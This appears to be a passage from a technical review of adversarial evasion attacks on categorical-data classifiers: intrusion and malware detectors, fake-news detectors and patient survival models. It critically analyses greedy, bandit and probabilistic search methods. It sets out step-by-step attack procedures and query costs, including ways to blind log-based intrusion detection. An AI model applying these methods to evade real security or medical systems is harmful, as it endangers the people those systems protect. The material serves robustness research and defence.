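| Intrusions, plain | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| Intrusions, noisy | 1.20 | 1.78 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.98 |
| Intrusions, positive | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.78 |
| Patients, plain | 1.00 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 3.06 | 3.63 |
| Patients, noisy | 1.00 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.74 | 2.78 |
| Patients, positive | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 1.96 | 3.46 |

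FSGS succeeded on every input. OMPGS succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent within its one-minute limit, and GradAttack on 97 to 100 per cent. Random candidates with a shortlist of 10 succeeded on 89 to 94 per cent of the intrusion sequences but only 7 to 45 per cent of the patients, so their averages for patients cover only a minority of easy cases.

The first column is the most alarming one. For nearly every sequence and every patient there was a single edit that changed the prediction, and FSGS found it by trying them all. Asking for a probability of 0.7 hardly mattered, since the averages were then between 1.00 and 1.03. (The 1.20 for the noisy network on intrusions looks like a slip or the result of using different inputs, because FSGS needed only 1.00 changes to reach 0.7 on the same network, and a change that reaches 0.7 has also reached 0.5.)

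Random search gives some indication of how common damaging edits are. On the plain intrusion classifier it needed about two rounds of 10 candidates, so roughly 20 random substitutions were usually enough to find a successful attack. That makes the intrusion data a rather easy test for a search method. In the patient records, damaging edits exist for every patient but are much rarer. Random search with 2 to 10 candidates per round found them for only 10 to 25 per cent of patients on the plain network, so shortlisting candidates by gradient is clearly worthwhile there.

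Testing the shortlisted candidates was as important as choosing them. A variant of OMPGS that picks at random from a shortlist of 10 needed 3.37 changes on the plain intrusion classifier, more than twice as many as OMPGS. This agrees with the language-model measurements in the previous section, where the gradient worked as a coarse filter but did poorly within the shortlist.

GradAttack's figures need careful interpretation because it performs worse as its shortlist grows. With 10 candidates, it made 3.86 changes on the plain intrusion classifier and 6.35 on the plain patient classifier. It takes the combination with the highest score, and in those runs it always finished in a single round, so it may well have made several changes when one or two of them would have been enough. An attacker could try undoing the changes one by one, which would probably remove much of the difference between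 GradAttack and OMPGS.

The time limits also make the success rates hard to compare. A full pass of FSGS over a patient record takes up to 826,000 evaluations, so finishing one within an hour can require about 230 evaluations per second. The paper gives no success rate for FSGS at 60 seconds, so the experiments show that OMPGS is fast, but not how its success rate compares with that of FSGS given equal time.

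Wang and colleagues also searched for a small set of actions or codes that would work against many inputs at once, by summing $g$ over those inputs. They compared the selected set with a ranking of actions or codes by how much changing each one alone moves the classifier's output. Of the five selected actions, three were in the top half of the ranking and two were in the top 12 per cent. Of the seven selected codes, five were in the top half and three were in the top 12 per cent. They took this to confirm that attacks exploit the most sensitive attributes. But a random choice would put on average 2.5 of the five actions and 3.5 of the seven codes in the top half, so the evidence is weak. The three codes in the top 12 per cent may be stronger evidence, since chance would give fewer than one.

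### Are smoother classifiers easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a smoother, more regular classifier is easier to attack. Their main evidence is the positive LSTM, which OMPGS fooled with the fewest changes on both datasets.

The FSGS results count against this if "easier to attack" means that less of the input has to change. One change was enough on all three networks, so they are equally weak by that standard. The guarantee is not relevant to these cases either. The first step of FSGS tests every possible single change, so if one change suffices, the search finds it whatever $\gamma$ is. The ratio matters only when the attacker needs two or more changes.

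The networks did differ in how often a shortlist contained a change that worked. On the positive intrusion classifier, two candidates were nearly always enough. On the plain one, OMPGS needed 1.52 changes even with 10 candidates, so the gradient must often have left the best single change off the list. This difference fits the idea that gradients are more reliable on a more regular function, but it only shows how easy an attack is to find with a particular shortcut.

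The comparison is imperfect evidence even for that narrower claim. Wang and colleagues describe the plain and positive networks as about equally smooth and attribute the difference in attack results to concavity. The positive intrusion classifier is also much less accurate, which alone may make it easier to fool. The noisy network, supposedly the least smooth, was slightly easier than the plain one for OMPGS to attack on the intrusion data but much harder on the patient data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attacks on the noisy network depending more on the data. With a shortlist of 10, GradAttack needed 7.67 changes against the positive patient classifier, compared with 6.35 against the plain one.

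A more basic reason not to read $\gamma$ as a measure of vulnerability is that it is a ratio of gains, so it stays the same if all the gains shrink together. Dividing every number in the three-change example by 10 leaves the ratio at 0.125, and greedy search still gets 19 per cent of the best gain, but the best gain is now 0.08, which is probably too small to flip a prediction. If a classifier is so smooth that its output barely responds to any change, greedy search would come close to the best attack on it, but even the best attack would be useless.

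Some of the same researchers later applied this idea to defence. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) train classifiers with a penalty that reduces their sensitivity to individual categorical features. Accuracy under attack was 0.4 to 12.2 per cent higher on average than with the best earlier methods of robust training. Making a classifier less sensitive can therefore protect it, even if the remaining attacks become easier to find.

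Being able to find the best attack is also useful to a defender. The guarantee can be rearranged to

$$g_{\text{OPT}}\;\le\;\frac{g_{\text{FSGS}}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which limits what any attacker with the same budget could achieve. Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, similarly use greedy search to certify robustness, for classifiers that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. Suppose FSGS raises the wrong label's probability by only 0.1 and the defender knows that $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. Then no attack within the budget can raise it by more than 0.25, and if the label flips only at a rise of 0.3, the input is safe. If all the defender knows is that $\gamma$ is at least 0.1, the limit is 1.05, which is more than a probability can rise, and the calculation certifies nothing.

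## Finding changes with fewer queries: bandit search and black-box assessment

FSGS and OMPGS, the greedy searches of the last section, go through every subset of the changes they have already chosen, so the number of subsets to check doubles at every step. This is a problem for an attacker who reaches the classifier through a web service, since the service may charge for queries, limit their rate or notice thousands of nearly identical inputs. Bao and colleagues' attack, FEAT ("fast and effective adversarial attack"), avoids going through the subsets by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem.

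### The multi-armed bandit problem

A gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of slot machines, each with an unknown average payout. If he always plays the machine with the best average so far, which is pure exploitation, he may overlook a better one that paid badly the only time he tried it. If he plays all of them equally often, which is pure exploration, he wastes coins on bad machines.

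The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard compromise. Each machine, or "arm", gets a score equal to its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the gambler plays the arm with the highest score. An arm's bonus shrinks each time he plays it and grows slowly while he plays others.

In FEAT, each arm is an input feature. Playing an arm means changing that feature's value, and the payout depends on how the classifier responds. The search makes one change at a time and checks the result, without going back to test every earlier combination.

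### How FEAT chooses a feature

1. Treat the presence indicators as continuous, compute the indicator gradient, and shortlist the $L$ features with the largest gradients.
2. Test a change to each shortlisted feature and record its reward.
3. Compute a score for each shortlisted feature, change the one with the highest score and keep that change.
4. After $\tau$ rounds of step 3, go back to step 1 and rank the features of the altered input again. Stop when the label flips or when the budget or the time runs out.

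The reward for changing feature $l$ is the lead of the best wrong label over the correct label $y$, plus 1:

$$G_l=\max_{y'\ne y} f_{y'}(\hat x)-f_y(\hat x)+1 .$$

The extra 1 keeps the reward from being negative. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, and the attack has succeeded once the reward passes 1. (This is the appendix's version. The formula in the main text subtracts the correct label's score on the unaltered input, which would not measure the lead.)

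After $t$ rounds, of which $t_l$ were spent on feature $l$, the score is

$$B_l=\bar\mu_l+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\bar\delta_l^2\,\ln t}{t_l}}+\frac{\ln t}{t_l},$$

where $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\delta_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature's rewards. The number $\alpha$ sets how much extra attention a feature gets for having unpredictable rewards.

Suppose that after 10 rounds an attacker is choosing between two log entries, A and B, with $\alpha=4$. The rewards are invented, and both features have a variance of 0.01.

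| Entry | Tries | Mean reward | Variance term | Trial term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.288 | 1.195 |
| B | 2 | 0.600 | 0.215 | 1.151 | 1.966 |

FEAT picks B, even though A has done better on average, because two tries are not much evidence. If B keeps returning 0.6, FEAT picks it for the next two rounds as well, then switches back to A.

Real runs are shorter than this. Bao and colleagues set $\tau$ to about a third of the budget, which is two rounds for a budget of five or six (though their appendix reports the best results with five or six rounds). Every shortlisted feature starts with one try, so the bonuses are equal and FEAT picks the best single change in the first round. That feature's bonus then halves, so FEAT usually picks a different feature in the second round, unless that feature's reward was much lower. For small budgets, FEAT therefore probably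 behaves much like a simpler method that makes the best two single changes and then ranks the features again.

Removing the variance term ($\alpha=0$) reduced success on the intrusion logs from 92 to 81 per cent and tripled the number of queries. Results were nearly the same for $\alpha$ values of 2, 4 and 8 on most of the data.

### What the cost formulas count

Bao and colleagues compare the searches by how many times each evaluates the classifier. The table applies their formulas to an intrusion log with $N=20$ entries and $M=1{,}102$ alternatives per entry, using a shortlist of $L=10$ and $\tau=2$. For FSGS and OMPGS, $T$ is the number of changes. For FEAT, $T$ is the number of times the attack ranks the features, so five changes need three rankings.

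| Search | Evaluations | 5 changes | 15 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(N-t)\,M\,2^t$ | 575,000 | 253 million |
| OMPGS | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L\,2^t$ | 310 | 328,000 |
| FEAT | $(LM+\tau)\,T$ | 33,000 | 88,000 |

(The FSGS figure for five changes is lower than the last section's 683,000 because this formula drops a log entry from the search once the attacker has altered it.)

The number of queries FEAT needs grows in proportion to the number of changes, while for the other two methods it doubles with each added change. But by these formulas OMPGS needs far fewer queries for a small attack, because it shortlists particular replacements, while FEAT shortlists features and then tries every value of each.

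FEAT's measured query counts don't match its formula. On the intrusion logs it averaged 111 queries, although testing all the values of one log entry would take 1,102. Perhaps the program also uses the gradient to choose the values, or counts queries in some other way. Either way, the measured counts are a better guide than the formula to how many queries FEAT needs.

### Results on reviews, logs, malware and patients

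Two of the four datasets are the intrusion logs and health records from the previous section. The third contains Yelp reviews with one to five stars. The fourth covers 20,000 harmless and 10,972 malicious Windows programs. It records whether each of 5,000 signatures is present or absent in reports of what each program did when run. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, then the average number of queries.

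| Data (budget) | FSGS | OMPGS | GradAttack | FEAT-B | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (6) | 97; 24,000 | 96; 7,000 | 78; 10,000 | 90; 2,057 | 97; 887 |
| Intrusion logs (5) | 80; 37,000 | 77; 127 | 59; 2,100 | 74; 2,500 | 92; 111 |
| Windows malware (14) | 88; 213,256 | 80; 27,758 | 67; 18,563 | 87; 9,959 | 91; 5,923 |
| Health records (6) | 84; 58,000 | 94; 35 | 94; 204 | 94; 7,108 | 94; 20 |

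Of these five methods, FEAT has the best or joint best success rate on every dataset and uses the fewest queries. On Yelp, two attacks made for text, TextFooler and TextBugger, use fewer queries (167 and 23) but succeed on only 88 and 64 per cent of the reviews. The Yelp classifier is easy to attack because it is right only 61 per cent of the time and changing its prediction from four stars to five counts as a success.

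Surprisingly, FSGS, the most thorough search, does worse than FEAT on the intrusion logs, probably in large part because of the time limit of 1,000 seconds per input. FSGS made about 270 evaluations per second on the logs, so it would run out of time during the fourth change. On the health records it made about 120 per second, too slow to finish even the first step on the longest records. FEAT's higher success rate is therefore partly due to its speed.

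In the earlier experiments on these logs, FSGS fooled the classifier every time, nearly always with one change. The limit doesn't explain why it sometimes failed here, because testing all the single changes takes less than a minute and a half. The logs on which it failed must have needed more than one change, so the two classifiers evidently differ, although both are LSTMs. The running times are also erratic. When the budget rose from five to six, FSGS used nearly twice as many queries on the logs but took less than half as long.

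### What the gradient shortlist contributes

FEAT-B runs the same bandit search as FEAT but draws its features at random instead of ranking them by gradient. How much this lowers the success rate depends on how many features matter. On the intrusion logs, changing one feature moves the classifier's output by more than 0.5 on average, and no other feature moves it by as much as 0.2. A random draw can easily miss that feature, and FEAT-B's success rate was 18 points lower than FEAT's. The 5,000 malware signatures all have nearly the same influence, and on those FEAT-B's success rate was only four points lower.

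The health records also have a few influential features. FEAT-B matched FEAT's 94 per cent there but needed about 350 times as many queries. Some of FEAT's advantage may come from renewing its shortlist every $\tau$ rounds, whereas the complexity formula for FEAT-B implies a single draw at the start.

OMPGS and FEAT both rank by gradient, so comparing them shows more about the effect of the bandit search. They used similar numbers of queries on the intrusion logs and health records, so most of the reduction from FSGS must come from the gradient there. On the reviews and the malware, FEAT used between an eighth and a fifth of OMPGS's queries, so avoiding the subsets reduced the number of queries substantially.

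Bao and colleagues support the shortlist with a theorem that bounds how far a change can move the score, given the gradient's size and the classifier's smoothness. This upper bound can justify leaving a feature out, but it does not show that the features at the top of the list are worth changing.

### What a query count leaves out

FEAT needs the classifier's gradients as well as its confidence scores, while FSGS and FEAT-B need only the scores. Someone who can only query the classifier therefore can't use FEAT, although it takes only 111 queries. For them, the relevant comparison is between FEAT-B, which succeeds 74 per cent of the time with 2,500 queries, and FSGS, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time with 37,000.

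The query count also leaves out the gradient calculations. OMPGS computes a gradient for every subset of its changes, while FEAT computes one per ranking. On the intrusion logs, OMPGS made 127 queries and FEAT made 111, but OMPGS took 2.0 seconds per input and FEAT took 0.28. On the health records, OMPGS took 27.5 seconds and FEAT took 0.35. The running time matters to a company testing its own model, while the query count matters to an outsider.

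### The regret bound and its assumptions

Regret is the reward that a gambler loses by not playing the best arm every time. Let $\Delta_l$ be the gap between the average reward of feature $l$ and that of the best feature, and let $\delta_l^2$ be the variance of its rewards. Bao and colleagues prove that the expected regret of FEAT after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[8\Big(\frac{\delta_l^2}{\Delta_l}+2\Big)\ln T+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-2}\,\Delta_l\Big].$$

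The bound grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero over a long run. FEAT's runs are too short for this to help. With 10 features and five rounds, the terms $16\ln T$ alone add up to 257, but rewards lie between 0 and 2, so the total loss over five rounds cannot exceed 10. The bound becomes informative only after about 500 rounds, and FEAT restarts after a handful.

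Regret also measures the search against repeatedly playing the single best arm. An attacker has little use for changing the same log entry five times. He wants the best combination of five entries, which low regret doesn't guarantee.

The proof also assumes that each feature's rewards keep the same distribution throughout. But FEAT keeps its changes, so every round alters the input on which the next one is tested. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved stability, and offer measurements instead. For the 10 most sensitive features, the standard deviation of the reward over a few consecutive rounds was less than 1 per cent of its mean on all four datasets. This supports the assumption but is odd for an attack in progress, because the reward is the wrong label's lead and a helpful change has to raise it. If rewards hardly moved over several rounds, the later changes probably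 added very little.

### Assessing a classifier from outside

The owner of a classifier can use the same searches to assess how vulnerable it is. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), Bao and colleagues use information theory to analyze adversarial risk, which is the error to expect when inputs are under attack. They identify sensitive features as one of the main sources of that risk. If a classifier's output depends heavily on a few features, an attacker who can change them can make its decisions unstable. Bao and colleagues then use greedy search to certify individual inputs.

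Orsini and colleagues turned this into AdvCat, a proposed assessment service for security classifiers. The owner provides test inputs with every category value replaced by a number, so the assessor doesn't know what any of the features mean. The owner also lets the assessor query the classifier, which returns a label and a confidence. AdvCat attacks each input and reports how far the accuracy falls. It also accepts lists of permitted values, which specify which changes make sense.

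Their guarantee for FSGS uses the submodularity ratio $\gamma$ and measures an attack by the correct label's remaining lead. If some attack within the budget can flip the label, FSGS is certain to reduce that lead to $e^{-\gamma}$ or less. An input therefore counts as safe if the correct label still leads by more than $e^{-\gamma}$ after FSGS finishes. The lead must exceed 0.37 for $\gamma=1$, 0.61 for $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.90 for $\gamma=0.1$.

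This test requires a known lower limit for $\gamma$. Orsini and colleagues' formula for it uses the classifier's gradients and curvature, which an assessor with only query access doesn't have. In practice, then, AdvCat shows that a classifier is at least as weak as reported, and a better attack might reveal it to be weaker still. An owner with access to the gradients can instead use the measure by Zhou and colleagues, which estimates the classifier's sensitivity to each feature without searching for attacks.

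Besides FSGS, AdvCat offers two searches that need fewer evaluations. Stochastic greedy search (SGS) tests only $r$ randomly chosen features at each step, again with all the subsets. UCBS is a bandit search over all the features, without a gradient shortlist. For five changes to a sequence of 10 events with 1,102 alternatives each, FSGS needs up to 234,000 evaluations, SGS with $r=3$ about 102,000 and UCBS about 11,000.

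The theory behind the searches that use fewer queries is less sound. The guarantee for SGS is a share $(1+1/\gamma)^{-2}$ of the best result, or 25 per cent for $\gamma=1$, whatever the value of $r$. That can't be right for small $r$. If only one feature in ten has any effect and SGS draws a single feature for a single step, it finds the right one only a tenth of the time.

UCBS averages each feature's reward over all the rounds, counting a zero for every round in which it tried another feature. A feature that earned 0.9 on its only try in 10 rounds therefore gets an average of 0.09. This penalises rarely tried features, which the bonus is supposed to favour. The regret bound that Orsini and colleagues quote applies to the ordinary rule, which averages only over the rounds in which the gambler played that arm.

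### AdvCat on fake news and intrusion detectors

Orsini and colleagues tested fake-news detectors on two collections. FakeNewsNet has 778 news articles, and the attack could paraphrase up to 35 per cent of an article's sentences. LIAR has 12,791 short political statements, and the attack could replace up to 10 per cent of the words.

They also tested DeepLog, which learns from normal system logs to predict the next event and raises an alarm if the actual event isn't among its top predictions. The two sets of logs were HDFS, from a cluster of more than 200 rented Amazon machines, and the intrusion data. The attack could alter five of the 10 events DeepLog reads. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DeepLog is counted as correct if the true event is among its top nine predictions.

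| Detector and data | No attack | FSGS | SGS | UCBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain network with word2vec embeddings, FakeNewsNet | 92 | 55 | 54 | 57 |
| plain network with BERT, FakeNewsNet | 82 | 13 | 13 | 19 |
| convolutional network with BERT, LIAR | 61 | 20 | 16 | 33 |
| DeepLog, HDFS logs | 99 | 0 | 8.5 | 36 |
| DeepLog, intrusion logs | 95 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On FakeNewsNet, the simplest detector, which used Word2vec, was the most accurate and the hardest to fool. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a fixed embedding. Under attack, this detector kept more than half its accuracy, while the one using BERT lost most of its accuracy.

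We can't infer from the detectors' collapse on LIAR how a good detector would perform under attack, because these detectors had learned so little that they were easy to disrupt. Before any attack, they were right 57 to 62 per cent of the time on a choice between two labels, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

DeepLog is a more worrying case because it worked well before the attack. In a further test on HDFS, the attack altered 30 per cent of the windows in each session. Under FSGS, the share of abnormal sessions detected fell from 55 per cent to zero, and false alarms rose from 0.13 per cent of normal sessions to nearly all of them. An intruder trying to avoid detection would want only the first effect, but the second could also help by hiding real alarms among false ones.

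UCBS consistently required the least computation and was usually the weakest attack. Orsini and colleagues conclude that FSGS is the strongest of the three, but on LIAR with the 10 per cent budget, SGS reduced accuracy more than FSGS did for all six detectors. The 1,000-second limit may again have stopped FSGS early. So when an assessor has a fixed amount of time, the most thorough search is not always the best choice.

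### Query-only attacks on patient records

A survival model predicts how long a patient has before some event, which hospitals can use to decide who is most urgent. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked four such models using only their predictions. The event was acute kidney injury, and the data covered 77,809 patients. Of these, 84 per cent were censored, meaning that the event did not occur while they were under observation.

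The attack doesn't limit the number of changes. It uses a separate neural network to turn the original and the altered record into vectors, and requires their cosine similarity to stay at 0.90 or higher. For each patient it proceeds as follows:

1. Query the model with each diagnosis or drug code removed, and with each permitted related code added.
2. Score every such edit by the change in predicted survival time, multiplied by a factor that grows with the similarity of the two records.
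3. Make the edits in order of score and keep those that move the prediction the right way. When removing a code, also try replacing it with a related one.
4. Stop when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity falls below the limit.

A related code must belong to the same group as the original code in the standard medical classification and appear alongside it with a conditional probability above 0.75. The second rule excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are next to each other in the classification but almost never occur in the same patient.

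This attack needs fewer queries than FSGS because it scores each edit once, on the unaltered record, and doesn't search through subsets. It checks each edit again before keeping it, so it can detect when two edits cancel out, but it can still miss a pair that works only together. The attack takes about 18 seconds per patient.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whom the model ranks in the right order. Chance gives 0.5. When they attacked all 3,549 test patients, the index fell from between 0.62 and 0.71 to between 0.06 and 0.08. On DeepSurv, one of the four models, it fell from 0.69 to 0.06, while random edits only brought it down to 0.56. (The paper calls this a reduction of 63.56 per cent, but that is roughly the fall in points. In relative terms it is 92 per cent.)

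An index near zero means that the model ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. To achieve that, the attacker has to know the right order. The strategy first lowers the predicted survival of the censored patients, then raises the other patients' predictions above theirs, one by one, in an order based on the other patients' true survival times. So the attack needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need a great deal of information about the patients. The results for DeepSurv also depend heavily on the censored patients. When every patient in the test had an observed event, DeepSurv's index started at only 0.55 and fell to 0.41.

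The similarity limit allows some conspicuous edits. The attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, in 12.4 per cent of cases. This is a sensible way to influence the model, because heart attacks raise the risk of kidney injury, but a doctor reading the record would almost certainly notice it.

### When the attacker sees only the label

FEAT, AdvCat and SurvAttack all depend on a score that reflects even small improvements. If the classifier returns only its winning label, every arm of the bandit gives zero reward until one of them flips the label, so the average rewards give no guidance before then. Bao et al. and Orsini et al. both leave this case to future work.

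Good label-only methods exist for images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only the top label and tries to minimise the distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes. This distance can shrink gradually, so the attacker can use it in place of the missing score. For categories, the closest equivalent is the number of altered features.

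A simple approach is to start from an altered input that already has the wrong label and work backwards. For a log of 20 events, the attacker restores the original events one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label stays wrong. One pass takes at most 20 queries. The attacker can repeat the pass until restoring any single event would correct the label, but a different starting log might have led to fewer changes.

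MAB-Malware, a bandit attack from 2020, includes a similar clean-up. As *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) describes it, the arms are modifications to a Windows program, such as appending harmless content or renaming a section. The attack applies them until the program evades the detector or the budget runs out. The bandit treats the modifications as independent and tends to collect unnecessary ones, so a second stage tries leaving out each one and discards those that aren't needed. The attack alters programs rather than feature vectors, so it also avoids the problem of turning a vector back into a working file.

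*Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a decision-based attack, meaning one that relies only on the classifier's decisions, for tables with both numbers and categories. The paper reports that the attack is effective with few queries.

Another way around limited access is to train a substitute classifier. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, describes hybrid attacks that build adversarial examples on the substitute and then refine them with queries to the real target. In principle, an outsider could use the substitute's gradients to give FEAT a shortlist and get the rewards from the target. Orsini and colleagues ruled out substitute classifiers for AdvCat because building one takes extra training data and some knowledge of the target's design, though an attacker may be willing to obtain both.

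## Optimising probabilities over categories, and training against the result

The greedy and bandit searches move from one real input to another and test changes as they go. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, replace most of that testing with gradient steps. Their attack, PCAA, gives each feature a probability distribution over its category values and adjusts the probabilities until inputs drawn from them tend to fool the classifier. It then draws and tests some real inputs. The attack takes about the same time whatever the budget, so they also use it for adversarial training. He, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version, with slightly different results, in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training*.

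### From one input to a distribution

Let $\pi_i^j$ be the probability that feature $i$ takes value $j$ in the altered input $x'$. PCAA draws each feature independently and looks for the distribution that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\,L(f(x'),y)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \Pr\big(x'\text{ differs from }x\text{ in more than }\varepsilon\text{ features}\big)\le\delta .$$

(The formula in the 2022 version has "at least $\varepsilon$", which would rule out nearly every change at a budget of 1. The text around it has "larger than".)

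The expected loss is an average over real inputs. If credit, debit and prepaid cards give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, and their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.33. The classifier scores only real cards here, unlike in the first section, where it scored a half-and-half card whose embedding belonged to no real card. An average can't exceed the largest loss it contains, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst input reaches that loss. So optimising over probabilities instead of inputs doesn't in itself change the best attack.

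It can change how easily an attacker finds it. In the three-change example that defeated greedy search, changes 1 and 2 gained 0.05 each alone and 0.80 together, while change 3 gained 0.10. Suppose PCAA currently makes changes 1 and 2 with probability $p$ each and change 3 hardly ever. Raising the probability of change 1 then raises the expected gain at a rate of

$$0.05\,(1-p)+0.75\,p=0.05+0.70\,p,$$

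because change 2 is present with probability $p$, and change 1 adds 0.75 when it is. The rate for change 3 is about 0.10. Once $p$ passes about 7 per cent, gradient steps favour the pair that greedy search missed. If $p$ starts close to zero, though, PCAA has the same preference for change 3 that greedy search does.

### Gumbel-Softmax and its temperature

The exact expected loss for a 20-entry intrusion log is an average over $1{,}103^{20}$ inputs, so PCAA has to estimate it from random draws. Ordinary random draws provide no gradient, because raising the probability of "prepaid" from 0.100 to 0.101 almost always leaves the drawn card type unchanged and occasionally switches it to another.

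There is a way of drawing a category that separates the randomness from the probabilities. Take the logarithm of each probability, add a separate random number $g_j=-\ln(-\ln u_j)$, where $u_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the value with the largest total. With this kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, each value wins with exactly its own probability. Gumbel-Softmax, which He and colleagues take from work by Jang, Gu and Poole, keeps the noise but replaces the winner with a softmax:

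$$x'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_i^j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((\ln\pi_i^k+g_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

The result is a set of relaxed presence indicators that add up to 1 and change smoothly with $\pi$. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. Take probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for debit, credit and prepaid, and suppose that the random numbers $u_j$ come out as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are −1.24, −0.54 and −0.05, so prepaid wins this draw in spite of its low probability. The relaxed indicators are:

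| Temperature | Debit | Credit | Prepaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At a low temperature, each draw is almost a real card, so the classifier's loss is close to its loss on a real input. But the softmax is nearly flat there, so most draws give hardly any gradient, while the few in which two values almost tie give a very large one. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but the draws are blends that don't correspond to any card.

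The blends can mislead the attack in the same way as other relaxed inputs. In the one-dimensional example from the section on text, the words had embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the loss at embedding $e$ was $2e-e^2$. Mixing two thirds of the first word with one third of the third gives the embedding 1, whose loss is 1. Drawing real words with those probabilities gives an average loss of −1. The expected loss reformulates the problem exactly, but Gumbel-Softmax only approximates its gradient, and the approximation depends on how the classifier responds to blends of categories.

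### The steps of the attack

1. Draw several sets of Gumbel noise, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\pi$ for each, and average them.
2. Move $\pi$ along the average gradient, after subtracting the gradient of a penalty on changes.
3. Clip the entries of $\pi$ to the range from 0 to a large constant, and go back to step 1 until the fixed number of rounds is over.
4. Draw 100 real inputs from the final distribution and discard those with more altered features than the budget allows.
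5. Test the rest. The attack succeeds if any one of them changes the label.

The entries of $\pi$ don't have to add up to 1 during the search, so there is no need to rescale them after every step. Multiplying all the entries for a feature by 10 adds the same amount to every total, and the softmax cancels it.

Step 5 favours the attack. If each draw has a 5 per cent chance of changing the label, the probability that at least one of 100 draws changes it is 99.4 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per draw, it is still 63 per cent. Plots by He and colleagues show one value dominating the distribution of each feature, so their draws were probably much alike. Still, 100 random inputs within the budget would have been a useful baseline, especially for the intrusion logs, where about 20 random substitutions were usually enough to fool the classifier of 2020.

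### What the penalty counts

The limit on changes in the original problem isn't something a gradient method can use directly, so PCAA replaces it with a penalty. Write $\pi_i^{x_i}$ for the probability that feature $i$ keeps its original value. The attack then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\,L(f(x'),y)\;-\;\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i -\ln\pi_i^{x_i}-\zeta\Big).$$

Each term of the sum is the cross-entropy between the original value and the new distribution. He and colleagues use the sum as an approximation to the number of altered features, with $\zeta$ as the allowance and $\lambda$ as the price of exceeding it. (The weights have to be rescaled to probabilities here, since multiplying them all by 10 would otherwise lower the penalty without changing a single draw.)

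The approximation is good when every change is unlikely, but inaccurate when changes are likely. If each of 20 features keeps its value with probability 0.9, the expected number of changes is 2 and the sum is $-20\ln 0.9=2.11$.

| Distribution over 20 features | Expected changes | Sum | Chance of drawing the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| each changes with probability 0.1 | 2 | 2.11 | 12% |
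| one changes with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 10% |
| two change with probability 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| one is certain to change | 1 | infinite | 0 |

The last column shows the chance that no feature changes, which is what the sum measures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the sum is minus the logarithm of this chance. Two distributions with the same chance of returning the original input therefore get the same penalty, even if one alters many more features than the other when it alters any.

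The penalty is a conservative way to enforce a budget. Since $-\ln(1-p)$ is never less than $p$, the sum is never below the expected number of changes, so holding it under $\zeta$ holds the expected number under $\zeta$ too. But the penalty weighs most heavily on the kind of distribution an attacker wants, one that changes a few features almost for certain and leaves the others alone. Its pull towards the original value is proportional to $1/\pi_i^{x_i}$, so it is 10 times as strong when the probability of keeping that value is 0.1 as when it is near 1, and 100 times as strong at 0.01. With a finite $\lambda$ the attack can still reach such a distribution, and judging by the plots it did.

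A simpler penalty would be the expected number of changes, $\sum_i(1-\pi_i^{x_i})$. It is just as smooth, and a change that is certain to happen adds exactly 1. If some changes cost more than others, as in fraud, an attacker could weight each term by its cost.

### Success and running time

He and colleagues compared PCAA with four searches on the intrusion logs, news items and gene sequences. The news items come from AG's News, the collection used to train HotFlip's classifier. Each position in them can hold one of 70 characters, and a character-level convolutional network classifies them. The gene sequences, from the Splice dataset, have 60 positions with five possible values each. An LSTM classifies both the gene sequences and the logs.

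The most nearly exhaustive search tries every value of every feature by itself, picks the $\varepsilon$ features with the largest effect on the loss, then tries every combination of values for those features. Greedy Attack (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*) chooses features the same way but then sets them one at a time, each to its best value. The other two searches are variants that choose features by gradient size instead. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, then the average running time in seconds. A dash means a running time of more than 10 hours.

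| Data | Search | Budget 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | exhaustive | 66.1; 39 | 81.2; 2,028 | – | – | – |
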